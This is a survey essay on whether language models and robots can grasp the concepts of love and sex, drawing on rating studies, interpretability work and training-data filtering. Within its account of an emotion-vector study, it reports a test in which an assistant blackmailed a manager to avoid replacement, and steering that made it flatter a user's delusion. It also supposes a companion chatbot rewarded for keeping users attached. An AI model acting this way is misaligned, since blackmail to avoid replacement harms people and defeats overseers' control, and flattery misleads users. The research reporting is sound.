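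Other robots have used bodily experience for other kinds of abstract word. Xie, Maharjan and colleagues (2024), in *From Concrete to Abstract*, mention robots that learned about numbers using their fingers, and an iCub memory system that retrieves past events along with the emotions associated with them. Their own system has no body. It learns from labelled photographs, starting with "goldfish" and working up through "fish" to "animal". It named the specific kind correctly 81 per cent of the time and the broader kind, such as "fish", 93 per cent. So a system can build general concepts from specific ones without a body. But "love" is not abstract in the way that "animal" is. People can find examples of animals by looking, but two photographs of a couple holding hands may look identical even though one couple is in love and the other is posing for an advertisement.

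In 2025 Prasanna Vijayaraghavan, Jun Tani and colleagues reported that a robot arm had learned short instructions for moving blocks at the same time as it learned the movements. It could then follow instructions that combined verbs and nouns in new ways, and it generalised better when its training had included more combinations. This is good evidence that a machine can learn language and action together, at least when the task is moving blocks.

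Much of the field started with language models and added pictures and robots afterwards. Kennington points out that children learn in the opposite order. He tried to reproduce their situation with small toy robots called Cozmos, but first had to check that people would treat one like a child, because otherwise the robot would miss the simplified, patient talk that adults use with children.

### A body with sensors and a body with needs

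Röder and colleagues write that a robot should understand that hot things can hurt living beings. A heat sensor would let it detect a hot object, but understanding hurt is harder because most robots have no stake in what happens to them. They have cameras, motors and sometimes a sense of touch, but no hormones, hunger or attachment to anyone. Very good artificial skin could let a robot measure the pressure of a kiss precisely without giving it any reason to want another.

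In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that must keep themselves in working order. Living things keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits they need to survive, a process called homeostasis. In Damasio's theory, feelings are an animal's experience of how well this process is going. The robots would have soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors, and would evaluate actions partly by the effect on their own condition. Man and Damasio suggested that such machines might have something equivalent to feelings and care about what they do.

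This was a proposal, not a report of a working machine, and people who doubt that machines can feel will not accept that regulating a battery is enough. A robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its dock when its charge runs low, and few people would say it feels hunger. But if a robot had a heat sensor and a need of its own, there would be some reason to say it understood the words "warm" and "want", which were enough to make sense of the invented dictionary's definition of love.

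However, self-preservation seems to be the wrong need to base love on. In the 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow separated baby monkeys from their mothers and gave them two dummies, one made of wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even when only the wire dummy gave milk, the babies spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. A robot that depended on one person to charge it would need her as the monkeys needed the wire dummy, but it would have no equivalent of what they got from the cloth one. Sexual desire has even less to do with self-preservation, because nobody dies from going without sex, and people often risk their health or safety to have it.

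Engineers could in principle give a robot other drives, including one to seek company for its own sake. Röder and colleagues describe learning programs that already have motives of their own, such as curiosity. Whether the robot would then want company, or only act as if it did, is the same dispute Jefferson and Turing had. Acting on the drive might be enough for someone who thinks that concepts require purposes, but someone who believes in phenomenal concepts would ask whether the robot felt lonely.

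### Whether conversation makes a language model a participant

A language model that talks to people gets replies that depend on what it says, which Kuhl's babies didn't get from the television. When a user tells an assistant that her boyfriend has stopped answering her messages, for example, the assistant can ask how long it has been, and she can answer. A toddler on a video call gets this kind of reply too, but the toddler also learns from the call, whereas a conversation usually doesn't change the assistant's weights.

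Post-training does change the weights, by making the model's better-rated answers more likely. The model is then learning from the consequences of its own output, not just from observation. But most of what it learns this way is about giving advice. A rater who prefers one answer about a break-up is usually not the person whose relationship has ended. The model learns from her choice which answer sounds wiser to her, but she may never find out whether it would have helped.

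Some people treat a chatbot as a romantic partner, and a developer could train it on their reactions. The model would then learn from what happens when it tells users that it loves them. But if the developer rewards the model when users keep coming back, it might learn only how to keep them attached. Human seducers learn this too, and can become very good at it without understanding love any better.

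Externalists should be the least worried by all this, because users correct assistants. A woman might object that an assistant has described her husband's constant checking of her phone as love. If the assistant changes its judgment for a good reason, and the correction carries over to similar cases, it is taking part in the practice of using the word "love". The correction counts for less if it is lost when the conversation ends.

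Some of what people do in love, such as consoling, confiding and apologising, consists almost entirely of words. An assistant that comforts a widower is taking part in consolation in a fairly ordinary sense, whatever it does or doesn't feel. But it can't sit beside him at the funeral or give up a holiday to look after him. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, which gives them a little shared history with a user, but they don't have to choose between that user and somebody else they care about.

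Conversation supplies much less of what sex involves. A chatbot can exchange sexual messages, as couples who live apart do, but it can't touch anyone, become pregnant, catch an infection or feel shy about undressing. It can refuse a sexual request, as assistants often do, but it has no body to protect by refusing. It may have read thousands of people's reasons for wanting a "no" to be respected, and many of those reasons depend on having a body that someone else could hurt.

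## How closely language models' concepts match human ones

The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that a machine without a body could not imitate people's answers to questions about bodies for long. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he suggested that the interrogator in Turing's game ask the machine to rate odd things, such as purses as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places, and compare its ratings with those of people polled beforehand. Most people have never considered such questions, but they can answer them because they have swung bags and jumped into piles of leaves. French argued that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do would reliably give similar ratings.

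Questions of this kind are easy to write about love and sex, such as how good a lover's arm is as a pillow, or how good a dentist's waiting room is for a first kiss.

The computer scientist Peter Turney replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001). He answered a sample of French's own questions with a simple program that queried a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. The program used the number of results to work out which words occur together more often than chance would predict, as in the earlier table of counts for "love" and "kiss". The answers were sensible, so a program doesn't need a body to answer at least some of French's questions. But a small sample can't show how closely a machine would match people over a long examination, or on which subjects it would do worst.

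Later researchers have tested language models in a similar way. If concepts need a body, models should do worst on questions that people answer from bodily experience. They should do well on any subject people write enough about if language is enough to learn concepts. Believers in phenomenal concepts can accept either result, as they can with the experiments on blind people.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

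Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked plainer questions than French did and covered far more words. Their paper, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text.

The human ratings came from two sets of norms, which are tables of average ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as valence (how good or bad the thing is) and arousal (how exciting or calming it is, whether or not the excitement is sexual). For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through each of six senses, including interoception, and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the torso or the hands and arms.

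When Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) put the Lancaster questions to language models in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything by sensing or moving. The researchers therefore changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". This is a reasonable way to test for a concept, since a blind woman can know that sighted people experience rainbows by sight. But good ratings then show only what a model can report about people.

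The researchers then asked whether a model's ratings differed more from a person's ratings than two people's ratings differed from each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model's ratings differed more.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement, such as valence | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory, such as touch | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
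| Motor, such as actions of the feet and legs | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The models matched people best on valence and similar scales, worse on the senses and worst on movement. Only GPT-4 passed on any sensory or motor scale. In the 2023 preprint, which covered only the OpenAI models, GPT-4's rank correlation with people's average ratings was 0.93 for valence, 0.75 for touch and 0.58 for the feet and legs.

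A model could match people on each scale separately and still misjudge which things are alike, so Xu and colleagues also compared words on several scales at once. "Pasta" and "roses" both score high on smell, but pasta is more like noodles, which it also resembles in taste and appearance. This comparison comes closer to testing a concept's relations to other concepts, which matter most on the view that concepts are roles. Again the models agreed best with people on the scales that don't ask directly about the body. For the OpenAI models, agreement was only slightly lower on the sensory scales but much lower on the movement scales. For the Google models, it was much lower on both.

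### Why feelings were easier than feet

Xu and colleagues counted valence and arousal as non-sensorimotor because the questions about them don't mention a sense or a part of the body, though they accept that both may relate to bodily states. A person could learn from novels whether heartbreak is good or bad, even though feelings such as love and heartbreak involve the body.

Writers constantly show whether something is good or bad (its valence), but they seldom mention how much an experience involves the torso, even when it clearly does, as in a hug. A model that learns from text therefore has much more evidence about valence. If the models did worse on movement because there is too little text about it, more or better text should help. Someone who thinks that concepts need a body would say there is little text about it because people know these things from moving and don't need to write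 them down. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so the ratings alone can't show which is right.

For love and desire, the most interesting scale is interoception, which measures how strongly people experience something through sensations inside the body. In the preprint, GPT-4's ratings on this scale matched individual people's about as closely as people's ratings matched one another's, as they did for touch, sight and taste. GPT-3.5's did not. But the scale doesn't record which sensations people feel. "Lust" and "nausea" could both deserve high ratings, and a model could rate them perfectly without being able to tell how the sensations differ. The human benchmark was also fairly rough, since for each sense it came from only 105 pairs of people who had rated enough of the same words.

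Training on images may have helped GPT-4 match human ratings more closely. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight, and Xu and colleagues suggest that learning in one sense may carry over to others, such as touch. But the two models also differed in ways that OpenAI had not made public. GPT-4 also improved a lot on the interoception scale. Photographs don't show what a racing heart feels like, but they do show people blushing, crying and holding their stomachs, so perhaps a model can learn something about inner sensations from them.

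In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the published article, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that language alone gives a poorer picture of things people know through the body. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains, since this would make it hard to separate what people learn from words from what they learn through their senses. They point out that the study compared models with and without images, but did not do the same for sound or smell. This leaves a large gap in the evidence about sex, in which touch and smell matter at least as much as sight.

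### How a good score can hide a mistake about sex

We can learn little about any two words from a correlation over 4,442 of them. The invented ratings below rate how much people experience each thing by touch, from 0 to 5. They show how a model could do well overall and still be wrong about sex.

| Word | People's rating | Model's rating | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kiss | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1 | 2 |
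| hug | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2 | 1 |
| sex | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3 | 4 |
| love | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4 | 3 |
| marriage | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5 | 5 |
| jealousy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |

With n words and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Here four words are out by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. That is higher than GPT-4's real score for touch, although this model has rated love as more a matter of touch than sex. Anyone who wants to know how well a model understands sex should therefore look at its ratings for "sex", "kiss" and "caress", and not only at its average performance.

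Even a correct rating of "sex" would be hard to interpret, because the word has several senses. Raters should score it high for touch if they think of the act and low if they think of the category on a passport, and an average of the two scores describes neither sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* addresses this by collecting ratings of ambiguous English words in context. Researchers could use the same method to compare "they had sex" with "they asked the baby's sex", or "he loves his wife" with "he loves cheese", and check whether a model's ratings change as people's do.

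The norms may also have been in the models' training data, since both sets are public. Xu and colleagues got similar results when they checked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against other norms, but those were public too. The models' failures are better evidence that they had not simply memorised the tables. The Lancaster Norms cover touch and the feet, so a model that had memorised them should have done equally well on both. This doesn't rule out memorisation of the Glasgow ratings, on which the models did best.

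### Newer models and extra training

The four models in the published study are now old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste, morality and time, and the researchers compared the results with people's ratings from an earlier study.

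Newer models seem to have closed much of the gap with people on the senses. Averaged over the five sensory scales, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.85 for GPT-5.4. On the single movement scale, the correlations were only 0.39, 0.12 and 0.43, respectively. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who used different words and questions, but movement was where the models matched people least well in both.

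The sensory scores also rose steeply with size. Meta's Llama 3.1, which learns only from text, scored −0.16 with 8 billion weights and 0.73 with 70 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, another text model, scored 0.81, while a version of about the same size that also handles images scored 0.30. The high scores among the text models suggest that a model can learn a lot about how people experience things through the senses without processing a picture. The gap between the two Qwen models isn't evidence that pictures do harm, because the models probably differ in other ways as well.

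Developers can also train a model on human ratings. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes a method in which the model estimates a rating and training adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to the human one. Training on 2,000 human ratings substantially improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert which suggests that training on part of the Lancaster Norms also improves a model's sensory and motor ratings.

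If the model also improves on words outside the extra training, there are two likely reasons. It may already have learned from text how much touch a caress involves, and needed only to learn how people use the scale. Or, as *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* suggests, the ratings may have changed how its concepts relate to one another. In both cases, the model has improved without gaining a body. Harnad could reply that the ratings came from people who have bodies, but so did everything else the model had read.

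### What comes to mind first

A rating question specifies which feature the model should consider, but in ordinary life people usually have to decide for themselves which features matter. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore repeated two earlier experiments in which people described abstract words in their own terms.

In the first, the researchers asked each model to list, as spontaneously as possible, four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". The researchers used another language model to sort the answers into four categories: things people sense or do (such as "hug"), social situations ("friends"), inner states and emotions ("joy"), and verbal associations ("sun"). They worked out the proportion of answers in each category for each noun, then calculated how strongly these proportions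 correlated with people's across the nouns.

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights matched people best, with an average correlation of about 0.37. Chlapanis and colleagues estimated a human ceiling of 0.97, which is how well one group of people would predict another. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.26 and 0.30, so the larger and generally more capable models did no better. All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did, and they agreed with one another more than with people.

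The second experiment used 236 abstract words, half of them for emotions. The models had to give five clues from which a partner could guess each word, without listing mere associations. The best correlation was 0.36, against a ceiling of 0.91. The models did better on a separate set of concrete words, scoring between 0.29 and 0.53.

When the same 21 models answered rating questions, the best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling for this task as about 0.89 in their main text but 0.78 in an appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best model matched people almost as closely as possible.

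### How a model can do well at one task and badly at the other

Suppose someone asks a woman what comes to mind for "jealousy". She might say "my stomach turning over", "checking his phone", "my sister" and "fear". A model might say "envy", "rivalry", "green-eyed monster" and "Othello". If the researchers then ask how closely jealousy relates to emotion on a scale from 1 to 7, both may answer 7. The model can give a human rating for emotion when the question mentions it, but emotion isn't what it produces first when the question leaves the choice open. (These answers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Chlapanis and colleagues found.)

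People, too, can recognise things they fail to recall. Someone listing cities may leave out Canberra but recognise the name at once. So the results suggest that models weight information about inner states differently from people, but don't show that they lack it. The difference matters when testing whether a machine knows which features of a concept are most important, because Fehr found that the features of love people listed most often were also the ones they rated as most central.

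The comparison with people may exaggerate the gap. The ceiling of 0.97 is based on the averaged answers of two groups of people. Each model's score came from about ten runs, which vary less than answers from ten people with different childhoods and marriages. A fairer benchmark might be one person doing the task ten times, who would probably also score well below 0.97. But this can't easily explain why the models mentioned so few inner states, because an individual is about as likely to mention more than the average number as fewer.

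Style could explain more of the difference. The models in the study appear to be chat assistants, whose post-training rewards clear, informative answers. An assistant trained this way might answer "grief" with "bereavement" and "mourning", where a person would mention a lump in the throat. Chlapanis and colleagues instead attribute the difference to training on text prediction, which they think favours verbal associations. They could test this by giving the same words to models that have had no post-training. If those models mentioned inner states as often as people do, the assistants' style would be the more likely cause.

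Using a language model to sort the answers seems to be a smaller problem. The model agreed with a human annotator on 67 per cent of a test set, while the two human coders in the original study agreed on 77 per cent. But when people re-sorted the answers of three leading models, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01. Memorisation can't explain the low scores, because a model that had memorised people's answers would have scored higher.

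These experiments don't show that a model will give bad advice about love. A user who asks how to comfort a jealous friend has already pointed the model to feelings, much as a rating question does. The gap is more likely to matter when the user doesn't mention a feeling. For instance, if she asks how to divide the furniture after a divorce, a friend might notice that the hard part is deciding what to do with the bed she shared with her spouse, while a model might miss this.

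### Looking inside the model

A model's answers depend on how researchers ask the question, so some have also examined the activity inside the model. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two of Google's small Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features tracked human ratings of words fairly well. For most scales, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with the ratings. One feature that responded to emotional and motivational states had a correlation of 0.65 with the relevant ratings.

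These figures probably overstate the match a little, since the best of many features will fit any set of ratings partly by luck. But when the researchers strengthened a feature for inner states, the model mentioned inner states more often, so the feature affects what the model writes. This supports the idea that the models have the information but use it less than people do.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, where they work. They chose 171 words for emotions, including "loving", "jealous", "heartbroken" and "infatuated", and proceeded as follows:

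1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. A character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not contain the word or any direct synonym.
2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all of them.
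4. They removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

For "loving", the third step gives

v(loving) = average activity over "loving" stories − average activity over all the stories

The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to one emotion concept. Researchers can measure how strongly other text activates the vector. They can also add it to the model's activity while the model writes, which is called steering.

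### The shape of the emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the 171 vectors differed most along a direction running roughly from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. A second direction ran from calm emotions to intense ones. For the 45 words that also appeared in a study of people, positions along the first direction correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with human ratings of arousal at 0.66. Nook and his colleagues found that adults used the same two differences when they compared emotions.

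The researchers don't find this very surprising and expect simpler methods based on word vectors to show something similar. The test is also fairly easy. Love and pride are both pleasant, and a model could place them correctly on both scales without knowing that people feel love mainly towards others and pride mainly about themselves.

In another test, a user wrote that after 30 years of marriage he was still grateful to wake up next to his partner. The message activated the "loving" vector, though it didn't mention love. A further test compared two messages from a user planning a party for a tenth wedding anniversary, which differed only in whether things had lately been "really good" or "really hard". Just before the model replied, the "happy" vector was much more active for the "really good" message. The description of the party was identical in both, so the model must have carried information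 about the marriage forward from earlier in the message.

A model needs this ability to follow the story of Anna and the hotel receipt. Sofroniew and colleagues also found a pattern for what they call deflected emotion, such as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally anger someone. Anna's cold "Poor you" might well activate this pattern.

The model wrote the stories itself, so the vectors might capture its own clichés about love, and a test on more of its stories would only confirm them. The researchers partly addressed this by checking the vectors on a large collection of other documents, where each one responded most strongly to passages about the right emotion. The human ratings that the vectors matched also came from outside the model. But the vectors could still miss whatever the model left out of its love stories. It would be useful to compare them with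 vectors made from love letters by many different people.

### What the "loving" vector does

Steering shows that the vectors affect the model's behaviour, in ways that roughly resemble how the emotions affect people. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a score, much as chess federations rate players. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a test where an assistant could avoid being replaced by blackmailing a manager over an affair, it did so 22 per cent of the time without steering, 72 per cent with "desperate" added and never with "calm" added.

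Across a wide set of tests, adding the "loving" vector made the assistant more likely to flatter users or give way to them. In one conversation, a user said that her paintings predicted the future and that she was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the assistant politely explained how coincidences can mislead people. With the "loving" vector added, it told her that her art was a "profound gift" and ended with a yellow heart. Subtracting the vector made it reject her belief more bluntly.

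People expect honesty as well as warmth from someone who loves them, and a loving sister would probably have worried about the painter. The vector may therefore correspond to warmth or reassurance more than to love, which would make it what Mollo and Millière call "alien" content. This interpretation fits the vector's activity rather well, since it was active before the assistant's replies in all 12 of the researchers' everyday scenarios, including one about a colleague who steals credit and one about a burglar at the door.

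There may be another explanation, because strong steering pushes a model into an artificial condition and human love can make people uncritical too. A mother may believe that her son is a great painter because she loves him. Researchers could test the alternatives with stories in which someone speaks harshly to a person they love or warmly to a customer they don't care about. If "loving" depended on the warmth of the words rather than on whether the speaker cared, it would be a poor match for the human concept.

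### No sign of a lasting feeling

Love persists even when the lover isn't feeling it. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting state in the model, but the emotion vectors mostly reflected whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words. When a sad character was discussing train times, for example, the vector for "sad" might show little activity.

The researchers then trained a separate detector on conversations in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention an emotion. It picked the right one of 15 emotions 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the training conversations.

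They don't rule out a lasting state. A language model can look back at earlier text, so it may reconstruct a character's sadness each time instead of maintaining it. Their method might also have missed a state stored in a more complicated form. The result matters less to the question of concepts, because a reader can understand that Anna has been jealous since chapter two without being jealous for the rest of the book. It matters more to the claim that the assistant loves its users, because brief bursts of activity before warm sentences fall far short of lasting devotion.

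Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion. They add that this doesn't imply that the model feels anything. They also point out that the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters, whereas a person normally experiences only her own.

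### Whether the findings hold up, and what they leave out

Several groups have found similar patterns in other models. Sofroniew and colleagues cite Zou and others, who identified directions for several emotions and used them to change a model's behaviour. They also cite Wu and others, who found that emotion features were organised by pleasantness and intensity and predicted people's ratings of words in more than one language. Tigges and others found that a single direction could distinguish positive from negative sentiment. None of these studies exactly repeats the Anthropic study, but together they make it unlikely that the basic arrangement is unique to one model. Other studies offer much less support for the odd behaviour of the "loving" vector.

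All this work covers love better than sex. None of the 171 words plainly means sexual desire. "Infatuated" comes close to romantic desire. "Aroused" can mean sexually excited, but psychologists who study emotion often use it to mean worked up or alert. The 100 story topics include a former partner at a wedding and two strangers who discover they are dating the same person, but none is about sex.

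Researchers could extract a vector for "lustful" in the same way and measure whether it is closest to the vector for "loving", "excited" or "desperate". They would need to choose the source of the stories carefully, because an assistant that has learned to avoid explicit material might write 1,200 stories about lust in which the characters only exchange looks. Developers may also have filtered much of the more explicit writing out of the assistant's training data.

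## What text and images leave out about love and sex

Filters remove some of what people have written about sex, but most of what happens between lovers is never written down. This is a particular problem for the view that language is enough, because a learner that relies on the record people leave behind can find the concept of love only if that record contains it.

### Murders, hugs and quiet evenings

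Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". In other texts, a program that collected general facts found 934,721 passages implying that people have eyes and 1,568 implying that they have a spleen.

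Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons. People leave out what their listeners already know or can work out, as Grice observed, and they prefer to talk about things that interest others. Roughly,

frequency in text ∝ frequency in life × chance that someone writes it down

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the couples in a town spend 10,000 quiet evenings on the sofa for every 10 evenings on which somebody walks out. If people write about one in 5,000 of the quiet evenings and half of the walkouts, they leave two accounts of quiet evenings and five of walkouts. A reader who judged frequency from these accounts would think that walkouts are more common than quiet evenings.

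The bias is probably worse for love and sex than for most subjects, because ordinary conduct between partners is private as well as unremarkable. Many novels end with the wedding or begin when the marriage is in trouble. People write to advice columns when something is wrong, newspapers report affairs, and pornography shows sex staged for a viewer. Few people write about an ordinary Sunday when they had pleasant sex and then did the chores. The size of the distortion is hard to estimate without knowing how often these things happen.

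A careful reader can recover some of what people leave out. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. Similarly, "We haven't had sex since the baby was born" implies that couples usually have sex, and "He didn't even kiss me goodbye" implies that he usually kisses her. So a model can learn a lot about ordinary love from complaints about its absence, though it may get only a rough idea of how often people do these things.

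### Whether more data would help

Researchers have tested this with colours. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often when it has only one typical colour, and argued that language models inherit this reporting bias. But in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

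The bias may distort judgments of what is normal more than judgments of what is possible. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models of the time distinguished possible from impossible events better than likely from unlikely ones. Impossible events rarely appear in text, but unlikely ones appear more often than they happen. A model like this would rule out a letter falling in love with a postman, but it might be less reliable at judging whether more couples meet at work or on a sinking ship.

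Models usually learn from photographs together with captions, and captions have the same problem as other text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for captions that describe where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, described a spatial relation and 0.2 per cent a relation in time. Models did badly on these subjects. Using more data, larger models or captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem, but asking people specifically for the missing information helped.

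What is absent and when things happen matter a lot in love, but someone who posts a wedding photograph writes "Best day ever!", not "Her father didn't come" or "They made up an hour ago". Kamath and colleagues' results suggest that asking couples to describe an ordinary day might be more useful than collecting another billion wedding photographs, though couples would probably be more willing to describe love than sex.

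### The word list that banned "sex"

Developers then remove some of what people did write down. An early example is C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 used to train several language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex", so they discarded pornography but also any page of marriage guidance that used the word even once.

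Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the blocklist removed. Judging by their totals, it removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a forbidden word. When they grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by vocabulary, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

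The blocklist also removed some groups' pages more often than others'. It removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English but 6.2 per cent of those in English associated with white Americans, according to a statistical model that guessed the dialects. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a small sample of the removed pages and found that 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" and 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" were not offensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. So a model trained on C4 learned less about love between women, for example, than it could have learned from the unfiltered web.

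### What filters do now

Many developers now filter by web address instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one such filter, meant to avoid discarding legal and medical pages because of a single word. The UT1 blocklist is a common tool. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that schools usually use it to control internet access, and that its adult section had about 3.7 million entries.

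*FLUX* (2026), which describes a text dataset, and *From Data to Device* (2026), about a mainly German language model, still report using UT1. In *FLUX* it removed only 0.26 per cent of the text, including text from other categories of site. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) went further and blocked sites that often named dating services, accepting that this would remove many harmless sites. The block may also have removed some sites where people discuss whom they hope to meet.

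Sexual material can also disappear when developers select for quality. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classed 1.1 per cent of a cleaned web collection as adult content. A filter that favours educational pages reduced that share to 0.0 per cent, but another popular quality filter raised it to 1.3 per cent. Pages about contraception may survive the educational filter, since the classification puts health in a separate category. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes blocking adult sites and then giving much more weight to science and software in the mix of topics.

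Filters also miss some of the spam they are meant to remove. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found several clusters of adult spam in a cleaned collection of Slovak web pages. If a filter removes frank discussion of sex and leaves the spam, a model may learn a worse idea of sex than it would from unfiltered text.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) applied the old word list and three other filters to web text. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. Human annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that filters flagged. But there were only two annotators, and their 500 sentences were chosen to include many on which the automated systems disagreed.

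It is hard to know how far any of this applies to the best-known models. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that developers had become less open about their filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned no strategy for filtering harmful text.

Developers mostly rely on other neural networks to recognise nudity and sex in images. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports using one such classifier. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset, used three and discarded a picture if any of them flagged it, which removed 1.19 million images. The classifiers' labels describe what a picture shows but give little information about the people in it. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), for example, counts an image as unsafe if a detector finds any of five kinds of exposed body part. That test could reject a photograph of a mother breastfeeding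 but would accept one of a clothed man frightening his girlfriend.

Less is public about how video models are trained. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) draws on the history of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. Its developer trained the first models on largely unfiltered internet images and a later generation on filtered ones. After users complained, the developer seems to have gone back to including sexual images. People used the filtered generation less for sexual pictures, though other changes to the models may also have contributed.

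Removing sex from training text can also distort what a model learns about love. Regan and colleagues' raters thought sexual attraction was central to romantic love, but the two would appear together less often in filtered text. A model trained on that text might treat being in love as a warm friendship that leads to marriage.

### One word for love and pity

A model can also learn a narrow concept of love because it has read mostly one language. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) compares emotion words in 2,474 languages to find cases where one word names two concepts. Persian, for instance, has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. Concepts often share a word when speakers see them as similar.

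For each of 20 language families, the researchers grouped 24 emotions by how often they shared a word. They then scored how closely the families' groupings matched, with 1 meaning identical and about 0 meaning no better than chance. The average was 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Neighbouring families tended to group emotions more similarly. In nearly all families, though, the groupings depended mainly on how pleasant an emotion is and how much it stirs a person up, the same two differences that Sofroniew and colleagues found inside Claude.

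Across languages, love shared a word with eight other concepts: want, like, pity, good, need, happy, look for and ask. Jackson told Inverse that "want" and "like" were more closely connected with love in Western languages. Love and pity shared a word in several Austronesian and South American languages.

Someone who grows up using one word for love and pity may more readily see love in how a person treats the weak or the unlucky. English has a trace of this in "you poor love". Sharing a word doesn't prove that speakers share one concept for both meanings, since English speakers use "sex" for both an act and a biological category without confusing them. A model trained mostly on English can read that other languages have a single word for love and pity, but it will miss thousands of ordinary uses that show when people say it and to whom.

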